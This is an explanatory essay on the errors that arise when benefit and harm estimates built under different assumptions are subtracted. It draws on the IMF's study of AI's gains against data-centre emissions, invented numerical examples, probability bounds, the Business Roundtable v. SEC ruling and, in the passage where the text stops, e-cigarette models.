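# Combining separately built benefit and harm models whose assumptions differ

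## Why benefits and harms are estimated separately

Most new technologies bring both gains and losses, and anyone deciding whether to allow, tax or subsidise one wants to know which are larger. Usually, one team builds a benefit model, which estimates only the gains, another builds a harm model, which estimates only the losses, and someone subtracts the losses from the gains. The result is meaningful only if both models describe the same technology, used the same amount, in the same world, and teams that worked without contact are unlikely to have ensured that. This problem has long existed in pollution regulation and climate economics, and it has come up again in arguments about artificial intelligence.

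In April 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) announced that AI's gains to world output were "likely to outweigh the cost of the additional emissions" from data centres, a claim repeated in headlines such as Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost says IMF* (2025). The research behind it, *Market Developments and the Impact of AI on Energy Demand* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), used the IMF's own economic model to estimate that between 2025 and 2030 AI would add half a percentage point a year to world growth and a total of 1.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes to greenhouse gas emissions. Comparing the two required a price per tonne, which came from outside the model. The paper used the social cost of carbon, which is today's value of all the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do, and took the median from a review of the literature. That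 median was $39, according to Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025), for a total of $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion. The gain therefore comes from one study and the price of the harm from many others, which rest on their own assumptions about future growth, future warming and how heavily to discount damage that falls decades away.

The choice of emissions price probably matters little here. Axios adds that many economists and scientists would put it far higher than $39, but even at five times that price the emissions would cost about $330 billion. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a gain of half a per cent is worth at least $500 billion in the first year alone. The IMF's conclusion would therefore hold even if the price were much too low, as long as emissions are the only harm counted. Comparisons in which benefits and harms are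 closer in size don't have this margin for error.

### Reasons for the split

Benefits and harms are most often estimated separately because no one has the expertise to estimate both. For a rule limiting factory emissions, engineers can estimate what a filter costs, and market analysts can estimate how many firms will buy one and how many will close the plant instead. Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, can estimate how many fewer people will fall ill. When the harm is an accident too rare to have a record of past cases, risk analysts have to estimate its probability from those of the separate failures that would lead to it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes the same division in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, which defines benefits as the reduction in the value of pollution damage and costs as what it takes to control the pollution,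 and gives each its own chapter and methods.

Benefit and harm studies also have different sponsors, who ask different questions. A company wants to know how large a market is, while a health ministry wants to know how many hospital beds to plan for. Google's claim that AI could cut world emissions by 5 to 10 per cent by 2030 goes back, Euronews (2026) reported, to a consultancy's 2021 blog post that extrapolated from work with clients. Public bodies also have an interest in the results. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, blame some of the weak analysis behind past US rules on administrations' "self-interest in defending priority rules". A sponsor's choice of question can affect the estimate even if the sponsor does not cheat.

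Benefits and harms are also estimated separately because the available data differ. Estimates of what AI adds to growth can start from national statistics on output by industry, but nobody records AI's electricity use that way. *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), the longer working paper behind the IMF's claim, therefore takes electricity use from companies' sustainability reports, multiplies it by an average of industrial and commercial prices, and compares the result with total costs in the companies' annual filings, interpolating missing years. For its simulation of the world economy, the smallest sector in the database that could represent AI was the whole of information and communications technology. "AI" therefore means two service industries, data processing and computer systems design, in one part of the paper and a much wider sector in another. The paper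 is open about this difference, which arose within a single team's work. Two teams making such choices independently will seldom choose the same definition.

Separately built models may start from different estimates even of present conditions. Bogmans and colleagues started from the consultancy McKinsey's figure of 60 terawatt-hours for the electricity that data centres in the European Union and Britain used in 2023. The International Energy Agency started from 110 terawatt-hours for the European Union alone in 2022.

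Models built at different times can also rest on different assumptions. The IMF's model is based on the economy of 2017, when energy made up about 1 per cent of the information technology sector's input costs. Because AI companies' electricity share roughly doubled between 2019 and 2023, the model raises the American figure to 4 per cent by 2030. An older study would have had no reason to do so. Official guidance changes too. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in the White House office that reviews regulations, recounts how the Biden administration lowered the rate at which agencies discount future benefits and the Trump administration withdrew the change almost immediately. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the guidance with the lower rate applied to proposed rules only from March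 2024. It was gone by the end of February 2025. Two analysts who followed official guidance on the same proposal a few months apart could therefore have discounted its future benefits at different rates.

Academic habit also keeps benefit and harm estimates separate. Economists writing about generative AI have concentrated on jobs, inequality and productivity, and Bogmans and colleagues observe that this literature largely ignores AI's physical needs. Energy researchers have concentrated on forecasting demand. The IMF team describe their work as joining components "previously studied in isolation".

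Separate modelling can still make sense, because a specialist model usually covers its own subject in more detail than a general one. Some of the energy forecasts that the IMF paper cites multiply the number of chips shipped by the power each one draws. The IMF's own model has to keep 25 regions and 36 sectors in balance with one another, and it takes demand forecasts from McKinsey and JP Morgan as given. Its advantage is consistency, because the same simulated economy produces both the growth and the emissions. The EPA's advice on choosing between models is "horses for courses", which is sensible as long as someone checks afterwards that the models' assumptions match.

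### Basic concepts

Net benefit is total benefits minus total harms and costs, in one unit and over one period. If a rule requires factories to fit filters that cost $40 million a year, and the cleaner air prevents $100 million of illness a year, the net benefit is $60 million a year. The ratio of benefits to costs, here 2.5, is a poorer guide because it depends on how harms are classified. If the filters also leave sludge that costs $10 million a year to bury, the ratio is 2.25 when an analyst subtracts that sum from the benefits and 2 when the analyst adds it to the costs. The net benefit is $50 million either way. The Office of Management and Budget, in its draft *Circular A-4* (2023), warned federal agencies against relying on ratios partly for this reason. It also warned that a net figure can mislead when an important effect has no price.

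The baseline, or counterfactual, is the world without the technology or rule. The EPA describes it as the "best assessment of the way the world would evolve" in the rule's absence, so the comparison is between two futures, one with the rule and one without. If factories emit 100 tonnes today, and in ten years would emit 80 without the filter rule because old plants are closing but 50 with it, then the rule reduces emissions by 30 tonnes. An analyst who compares the future with the present will wrongly credit the rule with 50.

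An adoption scenario is an assumed path for how many people or firms use a technology, how much they use it, and which version they use. The IMF team's scenario for the United States, taken from McKinsey's "medium demand" forecast, has data centres using 178 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 606 in 2030. Such a path is an input to a model, and the model cannot be used to check whether it is right.

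The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future gain or loss counts for less than a present one. Economists give two main reasons for having one: money in hand can earn a return in the meantime, and people on the whole prefer to have good things sooner. Present value is what a future amount is worth today after discounting:

PV = X / (1 + r)^t

Here X is the future amount, r the discount rate and t the number of years until it arrives. At 3 per cent, $1,000 of avoided damage thirty years from now has a present value of $1,000 / 1.03^30, or about $412. At 7 per cent it is about $131. When gains or losses arrive every year, the analyst applies the formula to each year's amount and adds the results.

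A regulatory impact analysis is the official study of a proposed rule's costs and benefits, such as the one the EPA prepared in 2005 for a rule on mercury from coal-fired power plants. The baseline for that study included another rule, made final five days earlier, that would already remove some of the mercury, so only the remaining reduction could be credited to the new rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* treats such a study as one of several inputs to an agency's decision, which law and politics also shape. An integrated assessment model is a single model in which the economy, a hazard and the damage from that hazard affect one another. In the climate version, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming cuts production.

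### The duty to weigh both sides

In 1981 President Reagan ordered US federal agencies to regulate only where the benefits outweighed the costs. In September 1993 President Clinton replaced that order with a milder one, *Executive Order #12866*, which is still in force. It requires an agency to assess "both the costs and the benefits" of a rule and to go ahead only on a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. When choosing among approaches, the agency should pick the one with the greatest net benefits, unless a statute requires otherwise. For the largest rules, chiefly those that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more, the agency must also send its underlying analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House's reviewing office.

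The order calls for separate assessments of benefits, costs, and alternatives, although the decision has to combine them. Inside an agency, different staff may assess benefits and costs using different models. If the cost model assumes a shrinking industry while the benefit model assumes a growing one, a reviewer can fairly ask what the difference between their results means. Officials thus had to start checking for consistency before a rule went out.

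The EPA's guidelines are largely a list of such checks. Cost and benefit estimates should use the same assumptions about future economic and environmental conditions. If several models are involved, the analyst should compare their baselines and never combine results that rest on different baselines. If a group's losses count as costs, its gains must count as benefits. Both estimates should be in dollars of the same year. The time periods need more care because costs and benefits may end at different times. A rule against leaking landfills costs money now and may prevent illness only many years later, so the benefit calculation has to run longer than the cost calculation to cover the same action.

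The duty has weakened in practice. An order of January 2025 requires agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one and to offset the new rule's costs with savings, which, as Fraas and colleagues point out, compares costs with costs. In January 2026 the EPA limited nitrogen oxides from gas turbines and gave a dollar figure for the costs but none for the effects on health. It cited uncertainty about how illness responds to a given concentration of pollutant, how the pollutant spreads through the air, and what value to put on an early death. These uncertainties are real, but Fraas and colleagues reply that the agency's own scientific advisers had supported its way of handling them in past years, and that policymakers will give health less weight once it has no number. They seem right, because uncertainty is a reason to publish a wide range, and readers can easily take a missing figure to mean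 zero.

### Four kinds of mismatch

A mismatched estimate is a net figure whose benefits and harms were calculated under different assumptions. The two models may assume different levels of use, as when the benefit model has half of all drivers buying a new kind of car and the harm model has a tenth. They may use different baselines, with one comparing the new car with no car at all and the other with the older car people would have bought instead. They may discount future effects at different rates, such as 3 and 7 per cent a year. They may also omit a feedback, in which an effect on one side changes the quantities on the other. For example, a car that is cheaper to run gets driven further, which adds to crashes and congestion and uses up some of the fuel it was meant to save.

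## When one estimate can be subtracted from another

Subtracting a harm estimate from a benefit estimate gives a reliable net benefit only when both cover the same version of the technology, the same people and the same years, and use the same baseline and units. Under the EPA's consistency checks, an analyst also should not assume rapid innovation in one industry, such as the makers of pollution controls, while ignoring it in the others. Where the future is uncertain, the probability of each possible future must also be the same in both estimates. This condition is easy to overlook because a team may report its probabilities only in an appendix, or not at all.

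Let s stand for a scenario, meaning a full description of the technology, how much people use it and the world around it. The net benefit in that scenario is

N(s) = B(s) − H(s)

where B is the benefit and H the harm. If the benefit team worked with scenario s1 and the harm team with scenario s2, subtracting their results gives

B(s1) − H(s2) = N(s1) + [H(s1) − H(s2)]

The term in square brackets is the error. It equals the difference in harm between the two scenarios, so a mismatch in assumptions matters only as much as it changes the harm. If the teams assumed different populations but the harm doesn't depend on population, the error is zero.

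### A worked example

Take an invented tool that a share a of a country's firms adopt, where a runs from 0 to 1. Every firm that adopts it gains the same amount, so the benefit is 10a billion dollars a year. The harm comes from users getting in one another's way. The number of pairs of users grows roughly with the square of the number of users, so the harm is 12a² billion dollars a year. The net benefit is

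N(a) = 10a − 12a²

The net benefit rises to a maximum of about $2.083 billion when 42 per cent of firms use the tool, falls to zero at 83 per cent, and becomes a loss of $2 billion if every firm uses it.

Suppose the benefit team forecasts that 80 per cent of firms will adopt the tool, and the harm team forecasts 40 per cent. The table gives the result of every possible subtraction, in billions of dollars a year.

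| | Harm at 40% adoption (1.92) | Harm at 80% adoption (7.68) |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit at 40% adoption (4)** | 2.08 | −3.68 |
| **Benefit at 80% adoption (8)** | 6.08 | 0.32 |

Subtracting the harm team's headline figure from the benefit team's gives $6.08 billion, nearly three times the largest net benefit the tool can yield at any level of adoption. By the formula above, that figure is the true net benefit at 80 per cent adoption, $0.32 billion, plus $5.76 billion of uncounted harm from the extra users.

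This error can occur even when neither team is biased. In the example, both curves and the arithmetic are exactly right, so referees checking the two studies would find no exaggerated benefits or understated harms. The error can make the technology look better or worse than it is. A company sizing a market has a reason to study heavy use, but so does a safety agency planning for the worst. If only the agency does so, the result is a loss of $3.68 billion, which is more than the tool could cause even if every firm adopted it.

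The subtraction can be wrong even when the two adoption forecasts are close. If the benefit team assumes 60 per cent adoption and the harm team assumes 50 per cent, subtracting harm from benefit gives $3 billion. The true net benefit is $1.68 billion at 60 per cent adoption and $2 billion at 50 per cent.

### Averages over several scenarios

Forecasters often don't know which scenario will happen, so they average over several. Suppose adoption of 40 per cent and adoption of 80 per cent are equally likely. The expected benefit, meaning the average weighted by probability, is $6 billion. The expected harm is $4.8 billion, and the expected net benefit is $1.2 billion, which is also the average of 2.08 and 0.32. The agreement follows from a general rule:

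E[B − H] = E[B] − E[H]

Expected net benefit equals expected benefit minus expected harm, or E[B − H] = E[B] − E[H]. If p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and B(s) and H(s) are the benefit and harm in that scenario, the expected net benefit is the sum over all scenarios of p(s) × [B(s) − H(s)]. Multiplying out the bracket splits this sum into the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Each can be calculated from its own list of outcomes and probabilities, without knowing which benefit goes with which harm, so separate benefit and harm models can be used to estimate average net benefit.

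The proof uses the same p(s) for benefit and harm, though, and the rule fails if the probabilities differ. Suppose both teams study the same two scenarios and estimate the benefit and harm in each correctly, but the benefit team gives high adoption a 75 per cent chance and the harm team gives it a 25 per cent chance. The expected benefit is $7 billion and the expected harm is $3.36 billion, for a net benefit of $3.64 billion. If both teams used the same probability, whatever its value, the expected net benefit would be between $0.32 billion and $2.08 billion. If the teams swapped probabilities, the result would be a net loss of $1.24 billion.

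A different error arises when one team averages over scenarios and the other uses a single central one. Average adoption in the example is 60 per cent. The harm at 60 per cent adoption is 12 × 0.6², or $4.32 billion, and subtracting it from the expected benefit of $6 billion gives $1.68 billion, where the right answer is $1.2 billion. The harm team has gone wrong by taking the harm of the average where it needed the average of the harms. High adoption adds more harm than low adoption saves, because the harm curve is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as adoption rises. Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, states the general result: for any convex function f,

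E[f(a)] ≥ f(E[a])

With the harm curve used here, the gap in billions of dollars is exactly 12 times the variance of adoption (the average squared distance from the mean), so a variance of 0.04 gives a gap of $0.48 billion. If harm grows in proportion to use, there is no gap. If most of the harm comes from the first few users, the curve is concave, and using average adoption overstates the harm.

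The error remains even when both teams agree on the central scenario. Subtraction correctly gives a net benefit of $1.68 billion at 60 per cent adoption, but that isn't the expected net benefit when adoption might be 40 or 80 per cent. With more uncertainty, even the sign can be wrong. If adoption is equally likely to be 20 or 100 per cent, the average is still 60 per cent, but the expected result is a loss of $0.24 billion, because the $2 billion loss at full adoption outweighs the $1.52 billion gain at 20 per cent.

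The subtraction rule doesn't extend to products, and many harm models use products, such as the number of users times the harm each one does, or the chance of an accident times the damage. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a guide for risk analysts written for the US government's Sandia laboratories, multiplied two uncertain quantities that average 5 and 10. Depending on how strongly the two rose and fell together, the average of the product ranged from about 48 to 52. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average, ranged from 2.88 to 20.5. A harm team that multiplies two averages may therefore be somewhat wrong about the expected harm and badly wrong about the chance of very large harm.

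### Whether benefits and harms rise together

A government cannot tell from an expected net benefit of $1.2 billion how likely the tool is to do more harm than good. That depends on which benefits occur with which harms. The table compares three possibilities. In each, the benefit is equally likely to be $4 billion or $8 billion, and the harm is equally likely to be $1.92 billion or $7.68 billion.

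| Relation between benefit and harm | Possible net benefits ($bn) | Chance of a loss | Standard deviation ($bn) | Expected net benefit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit always comes with high harm | 0.32, 2.08 | 0% | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Independent | −3.68, 0.32, 2.08, 6.08 | 25% | 3.51 | 1.2 |
| High benefit always comes with low harm | −3.68, 6.08 | 50% | 4.88 | 1.2 |

For the invented tool, the top row is correct because adoption drives both benefit and harm. If the analyst treats them as independent, a quarter of the simulated cases combine the benefit from 80 per cent adoption with the harm from 40 per cent adoption, and another quarter do the reverse. The average doesn't reveal these mismatches because the impossible gains and losses offset each other.

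Ferson and colleagues report that risk analysts still commonly assume independence, even where they know it to be false, and they attribute this to mathematical convenience, laziness and a poor grasp of how much the assumption matters. They call it "wishful thinking" to assume independence without evidence. They warn that the middle of the resulting distribution may be about right, but the chances of extreme results can be badly off.

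Assuming that benefits and harms are independent can overstate or understate the spread of the net figure, depending on what links them. Uncertainty about adoption usually pushes them the same way, so assuming independence overstates the spread. Uncertainty about quality can push them in opposite directions, because a tool that malfunctions more often than expected both helps less and hurts more. In that case, assuming independence understates the spread. A technology is likely to have both kinds of uncertainty, and which one matters more varies from case to case.

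Zero correlation between two estimates does not show that they are independent. Ferson and colleagues took two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, with a correlation of exactly zero. If the two were independent, their sum would be below 14 about 12 per cent of the time. If nothing is known beyond the zero correlation, the chance could be anything from zero to about 40 per cent, because correlation measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

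### Limits when the relation is unknown

Even when nobody knows how benefits and harms are related, their separate distributions limit what is possible. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the benefit is low and a 60 per cent chance that the harm is low. Both must be low at least 30 per cent of the time, because the two chances add up to 130 per cent, and at most 60 per cent of the time. In general, if the chances are u and v, then

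max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ chance that both are low ≤ min(u, v)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. For the invented tool, u and v are both one half, so benefit and harm are low together between 0 and 50 per cent of the time. A loss occurs when the benefit is low and the harm is not, so its chance is also between 0 and 50 per cent. Assuming independence gives a 25 per cent chance of loss, but there is no particular reason to prefer that value to others in the range.

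Similar limits apply inside a harm model that builds the probability of an accident from the probabilities of separate failures. Ferson and colleagues worked through a textbook case, a pressurised tank that bursts if certain combinations of relays, switches and timers fail. If all the failures are independent, the chance of a burst is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. Without any assumption about how the failures are related, it lies between 3 and 14 in 100,000. The estimate that assumes independence could therefore be too low by a factor of four, even before it is subtracted from a benefit.

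The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov asked what could be known about the distribution of a sum when only the separate distributions were given, and G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981. Because subtracting harm is the same as adding a negative number, the answer covers net benefits too. Write F_B(x) for the chance that the benefit is at most x, and F_H(x) for the chance that the harm is at most x. The limits on the chance of a loss are then

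max over x of [F_B(x) − F_H(x)] ≤ chance of a loss ≤ 1 − max over x of [F_H(x) − F_B(x)]

The upper limit on the chance of a loss comes from choosing a threshold, such as $3 billion for the invented tool. The benefit always exceeds $3 billion, and the harm is below it half the time. The benefit therefore exceeds the harm at least half the time, so the chance of a loss can't be more than 50 per cent. The formula uses the threshold that gives the tightest limit. The lower limit comes from the same reasoning with benefit and harm swapped.

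Matching the highest benefits with the lowest harms gives the widest spread of net benefits, but it need not give the highest chance of a loss, so it can't replace the formula. With a third forecast for the tool, of 60 per cent adoption, and all three forecasts equally likely, the benefits are 4, 6 and 8, and the harms are 1.92, 4.32 and 7.68. Matching the highest benefits with the lowest harms gives net results of 6.08, 1.68 and −3.68, so there is a loss one time in three. Matching 8 with 1.92, 6 with 7.68 and 4 with 4.32 gives net results of 6.08, −1.68 and −0.32, so there is a loss two times in three, which is the limit that the formula gives.

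The two arrangements are bad in different ways, since the one with frequent losses never loses more than $1.68 billion. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) states that, in general, no single relation between the two quantities reaches Makarov's limits at every threshold. An analyst who wants the worst-case chance of any loss and the worst-case chance of a loss above $3 billion has to calculate them separately and should not present them as one scenario.

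Medical statisticians face the same problem. A patient in a trial gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody sees both outcomes, just as nobody sees which of a benefit model's results go with which of a harm model's. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) uses Makarov's limits for that reason. These limits are often too wide to help in practice, according to *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014), but they narrow when the analyst can rule out some combinations. For the invented tool, knowing that the same adoption level produces both the benefit and the harm narrows the range from 0–50 per cent to exactly zero. Knowing how the two sides are connected can therefore help more than refining either model.

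### Risk and ratios

Whether this affects a decision depends on what the decision-maker cares about. The EPA holds that a benefit-cost analysis should not take a position on risk, because it should reflect the values of the people affected, including their attitudes to risk. On that view, the expected net benefit remains the main result. But a government might reject any programme with more than a one-in-ten chance of net harm. It would then approve the invented tool if its analysts knew that adoption drove both benefit and harm, and reject it if they assumed independence, although the expected net benefit is $1.2 billion in both cases.

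Realistic changes in the spread of estimated net benefits can greatly affect the chance of a loss. *A missing error term in benefit-cost analysis* addresses the common practice of treating the random error in a model's predictions as zero. Adding an estimate of that error to a model of the US Clean Air Act made very large net benefits more likely, but it also raised the chance of a negative result from 0.2 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The case for the Act is still strong, though a more cautious reader might want to know which parts of the Act carry the risk.

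The relation between benefit and harm affects benefit-cost ratios more than net benefits, because it changes the average ratio but not the average net benefit. If benefit and harm rise together, the invented tool's ratio is 2.08 at low adoption and 1.04 at high adoption, for an average of 1.56. If they are independent, the average ratio is 1.95. If high benefits always come with low harms, it is 2.34, the highest of the three, even though this case has a 50 per cent chance of loss. Dividing the expected benefit by the expected harm gives 1.25 in all three cases, so anyone who must quote a ratio should quote that one.

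### Combining ranges

Many studies give a range instead of a full distribution. For the invented tool, the benefit team might report $4 billion to $8 billion and the harm team $1.92 billion to $7.68 billion. A cautious reader might subtract the high harm from the low benefit, and the low harm from the high benefit, and report a net benefit between −$3.68 billion and $6.08 billion.

Neither end of that range can happen. At every adoption level from 40 to 80 per cent, the net benefit lies between $0.32 billion and $2.083 billion. The reported range is more than five times too wide, and it makes the sign look uncertain when the tool does more good than harm at all of these levels. It also lets supporters cite a possible gain of $6 billion and opponents a possible loss of nearly $4 billion, both from the same apparently cautious study.

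Ferson and Kreinovich (2006), in *Modeling correlation and dependence among intervals*, define dependence between two ranges as any restriction on which values can occur together. For example, if the size and mass of a machine part are both uncertain, a large size probably goes with a large mass. Subtracting opposite ends of two ranges is correct only when there are no such restrictions, and adoption is a very strong restriction. The EPA similarly advises that when analysts vary several assumptions at once, the values they choose should be consistent with one another. It adds that a combination of extremes may be so unlikely that the analyst should comment on its plausibility.

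Subtracting matching ends, low from low and high from high, is better but not always right. If adoption could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, the matching ends give net benefits of $1.52 billion and $0.32 billion, but the highest net benefit, $2.083 billion, occurs at 42 per cent adoption. The safe method is to calculate the net benefit at each adoption level, then take the highest and lowest results.

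The ends of a range may also be percentiles. Suppose each team reports a 90 per cent range, with a bell-shaped distribution around averages of $6 billion and $4.8 billion. The 90 per cent range for the net benefit is then $0.32 billion to $2.08 billion if benefit and harm rise together perfectly, and −$2.31 billion to $4.71 billion if they are independent. It is −$3.68 billion to $6.08 billion only if one always rises as the other falls. A reader who subtracts opposite ends and calls the result a 90 per cent range has assumed this most extreme case, probably without noticing. If benefit and harm are independent, that widest range contains the truth about 98 per cent of the time.

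### Mismatches that cancel and mismatches that reverse the sign

Some inconsistencies do not invalidate a net figure. If both teams use prices from the same past year, the net benefit is wrong by the same factor as each of its parts, and its sign does not change. An amount added to both sides cancels out. If users of the invented tool pay its maker $1 billion in fees, and one team counts this as a gain to the maker while the other counts it as a cost to the users, the net benefit at 40 per cent adoption is still $2.08 billion. The two models can also use different methods, such as an engineering model of costs and a statistical model of illness, if they share their assumptions.

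Random mismatches cancel only over many studies, which doesn't help someone who must make a decision from a single study. If half the analysts of the invented tool pair high benefits with low harms and the other half do the reverse, their results average to the correct $1.2 billion, but each result is off by $4.88 billion.

An error in only one estimate, such as adjusting the harms but not the benefits for inflation, can reverse the sign of the net result if it is larger than the margin between benefit and harm. At 40 per cent adoption the ratio of benefit to harm is 2.08, so the harm estimate would have to be more than double the true figure before a real gain looked like a loss. At 80 per cent the ratio is 1.04, and an error of 5 per cent is enough. The conclusion of the IMF's comparison of economic growth from AI with the cost of its emissions held after a fivefold increase in the carbon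 price because the margin was so large.

Mismatched adoption assumptions are more dangerous than a fixed percentage error, because a harm that grows with the square of use magnifies any disagreement. Suppose the benefit team assumes 75 per cent adoption and the harm team 80 per cent. The tool yields a net gain at both levels, of $0.75 billion and $0.32 billion, yet the subtraction shows a loss of $0.18 billion. The error can also hide a loss. If actual adoption is 90 per cent, the tool causes a net loss of $0.72 billion, but if the benefit team assumes 90 per cent and the harm team 80 per cent, the subtraction shows a gain of $1.32 billion. Gaps of five or ten points are small compared with those between real forecasts. McKinsey and the International Energy Agency differed by almost a factor of two even on how much electricity European data centres had used in the recent past.

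## Different forecasts of how widely a technology is used

Forecasts of use differ widely partly because benefit teams and harm teams start from different measures of use. A benefit team often works from technical potential, which is what a technology would achieve if everyone who could use it did so and it performed as designed. This suits a team that wants to know whether the technology is worth promoting, and it does not require predicting how people will behave. The International Energy Agency, for instance, has estimated how much AI could cut emissions if it were widely adopted. Harm teams more often start from current use or expected uptake. Current use suits them because injuries and complaints come from people who already have the product. Expected uptake allows for price, habit, regulation and rival products.

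Combining a forecast of full potential with a forecast of expected uptake can hide a loss even when harm grows only in proportion to use. Suppose that 20 million homes could install a heat pump and that 4 million probably will. Each pump saves its owner $300 a year in fuel and costs the electricity network $350 a year in extra capacity. The pumps therefore lose $50 each per year at any level of uptake, which adds up to $1 billion a year if every suitable home has one and $200 million a year at the expected 4 million. An analyst who takes the fuel savings at full potential and the network costs at expected uptake will report a gain of $4.6 billion a year.

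Two teams can also agree on the total number of users and still mean different people, or different products. If users don't affect one another, the net benefit is

N = Σ a(g, v) × [b(g, v) − h(g, v)]

where a(g, v) is the number of people in group g who use version v, b and h are the benefit and harm to each of them, and the sum runs over all groups and versions. A single adoption figure hides all this detail. The question to put to any such figure is therefore: which a, for whom, and for which version?

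### Business Roundtable v. SEC

In 2011 a US court struck down a regulation partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had relied on two different forecasts of how widely it would be used. The SEC had adopted the regulation, Rule 14a-11, the year before. Most shareholders voted for a company's directors through a "proxy card" that the existing board drew up and that normally listed only the board's own candidates. A shareholder who wanted to run a rival had to prepare and distribute a separate card. Under the new rule, a shareholder or group that had held at least 3 per cent of the voting power for three years could put candidates on the company's card.

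Two business groups, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce, challenged the rule. Ginsburg's 2011 opinion for the Washington appeals court, *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, describes how the SEC's forecast changed. In its 2009 proposal, the SEC expected shareholders to use the rule at 269 companies a year. It cut that estimate to 51 for the final version, which had stricter conditions, including three years' share ownership instead of one. The court thought the lower estimate reasonable.

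The court held that the SEC's treatment of how often shareholders would nominate candidates was "internally inconsistent and therefore arbitrary", because it assumed few nominations when estimating costs and many when estimating benefits. On costs, the SEC argued that companies would spend only a limited amount fighting rival candidates, partly because few shareholders would qualify to nominate one. On benefits, it argued that shareholders would save on printing and postage, and it cited letters predicting heavy use. According to one letter, a survey of directors had found that about 15 per cent of listed companies, hundreds in all, expected a nomination. The surveyed directors were also answering about the proposed rule, which was looser than the version the SEC was defending.

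The SEC never estimated what companies would spend, although the Chamber of Commerce had told it that recent contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million each and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. If all 51 companies fought contests at those costs, they would spend between $41 million and $714 million a year, depending on their size. With 269 companies, the range would be $215 million to $3.8 billion.

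Some effects of such a rule don't depend on how often anyone uses it. Hayden and Bodie, in *The Bizarre Law and Economics of Business Roundtable v. SEC*, mention evidence that directors who are easier to replace become less complacent. Opponents feared that union and state pension funds would threaten to nominate someone in order to win concessions. Both effects work through threats, so the SEC could have predicted few nominations and large benefits without contradicting itself, as long as it didn't tie the cost of threats to the number of nominations either. Savings on postage, however, exist only if somebody makes a nomination.

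The court found the same fault in the SEC's decision to apply the rule to investment companies, such as mutual funds. The SEC had said that costs would be lower there because shareholders would use the rule less. The court replied that less use also means less benefit. The SEC had added that some costs would arise only if shareholders elected a rival candidate, which the court called an "unutterably mindless reason" for imposing the rule. The SEC had also failed to ask how many of the new nominations would merely replace old-style contests, so nobody knew how many extra contests the rule would bring. The court vacated the rule.

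Many legal scholars thought the court had asked too much. Hayden and Bodie argue that evidence about an untried rule will always be mixed, since nobody can test the rule beforehand. Mongone, in *Business Roundtable*, concludes that no SEC rule could survive such scrutiny. Nagy, in *The Costs of Mandatory Cost-Benefit Analysis in SEC Rulemaking*, reports that SEC staff had spent about 21,000 hours, worth $2.2 million, on this rule alone, and argues that the court's approach slows rulemaking and often produces only "guesstimation". Guynn (2013), in *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, also thinks the court went well beyond the usual standard of review, but accepts that the rules that get through might be better for it.

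These objections are strongest against another part of the ruling, in which the court demanded better evidence that rival directors improve a company's performance. They are much weaker against the finding on frequency, because an agency needs no new data to use the same forecast for both costs and benefits. The SEC could have shown both at 51 nominations and again at 269.

Later events suggest that even 51 was too high. Companies began to adopt similar provisions voluntarily, and 71 per cent of S&P 500 companies had one at the end of 2018, up from less than 1 per cent in 2014, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Latest on Proxy Access* (2019). Yet by early 2020 shareholders had used such a provision only once in the United States, according to the Forum's *Proxy Access* (2020). This is an imperfect test of the SEC's forecast, because the federal rule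 would also have covered smaller companies, few of which adopted the provision themselves. It still shows that the number of people who could use something is a poor guide to how many will.

### Two models of e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes deliver nicotine without burning tobacco, and most researchers think they are much less dangerous than cigarettes. They benefit smokers who switch to them but harm people who start vaping and would otherwise never have smoked, especially if those people go on to cigarettes. The two groups hardly overlap, so the net effect depends as much on who vapes as on how many people do.

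David Levy and colleagues published a model in *Tobacco Control* of what would happen if vaping replaced most cigarette smoking in the United States over ten years. If past smoking trends continued instead, the model projects that smoking would cause 26.1 million premature deaths between 2016 and 2100. In the optimistic scenario, smoking falls to 5 per cent of the population within ten years and vaping carries 5 per cent of the extra risk of smoking. Replacement would then prevent 6.6 million premature deaths and save 86.7 million years of life. In the pessimistic scenario, smoking falls only to 10 per cent, vaping carries 40 per cent of the extra risk, 1.5 times as many people take up vaping as would have taken up smoking, and vapers quit at half the rate of smokers. Replacement would still prevent 1.6 million premature deaths and save 20.8 million years of life.

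Soneji, Sung and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, started from observed e-cigarette use in the United States in 2014. They counted 3.49 million adult smokers who had tried to quit in the past year and were using e-cigarettes, and multiplied this number by the extra chance that vaping would help someone quit for at least seven years and by the years of life that quitting adds. They also counted 3.64 million people aged 12 to 29 who had never smoked but had tried an e-cigarette, and multiplied this number by the extra chance of starting to smoke, the chance that a new smoker would still smoke daily at 35 to 39, and the years of life lost to such smoking. To allow for uncertainty, they ran the calculation 100,000 times, drawing each input at random from within its margin of error.

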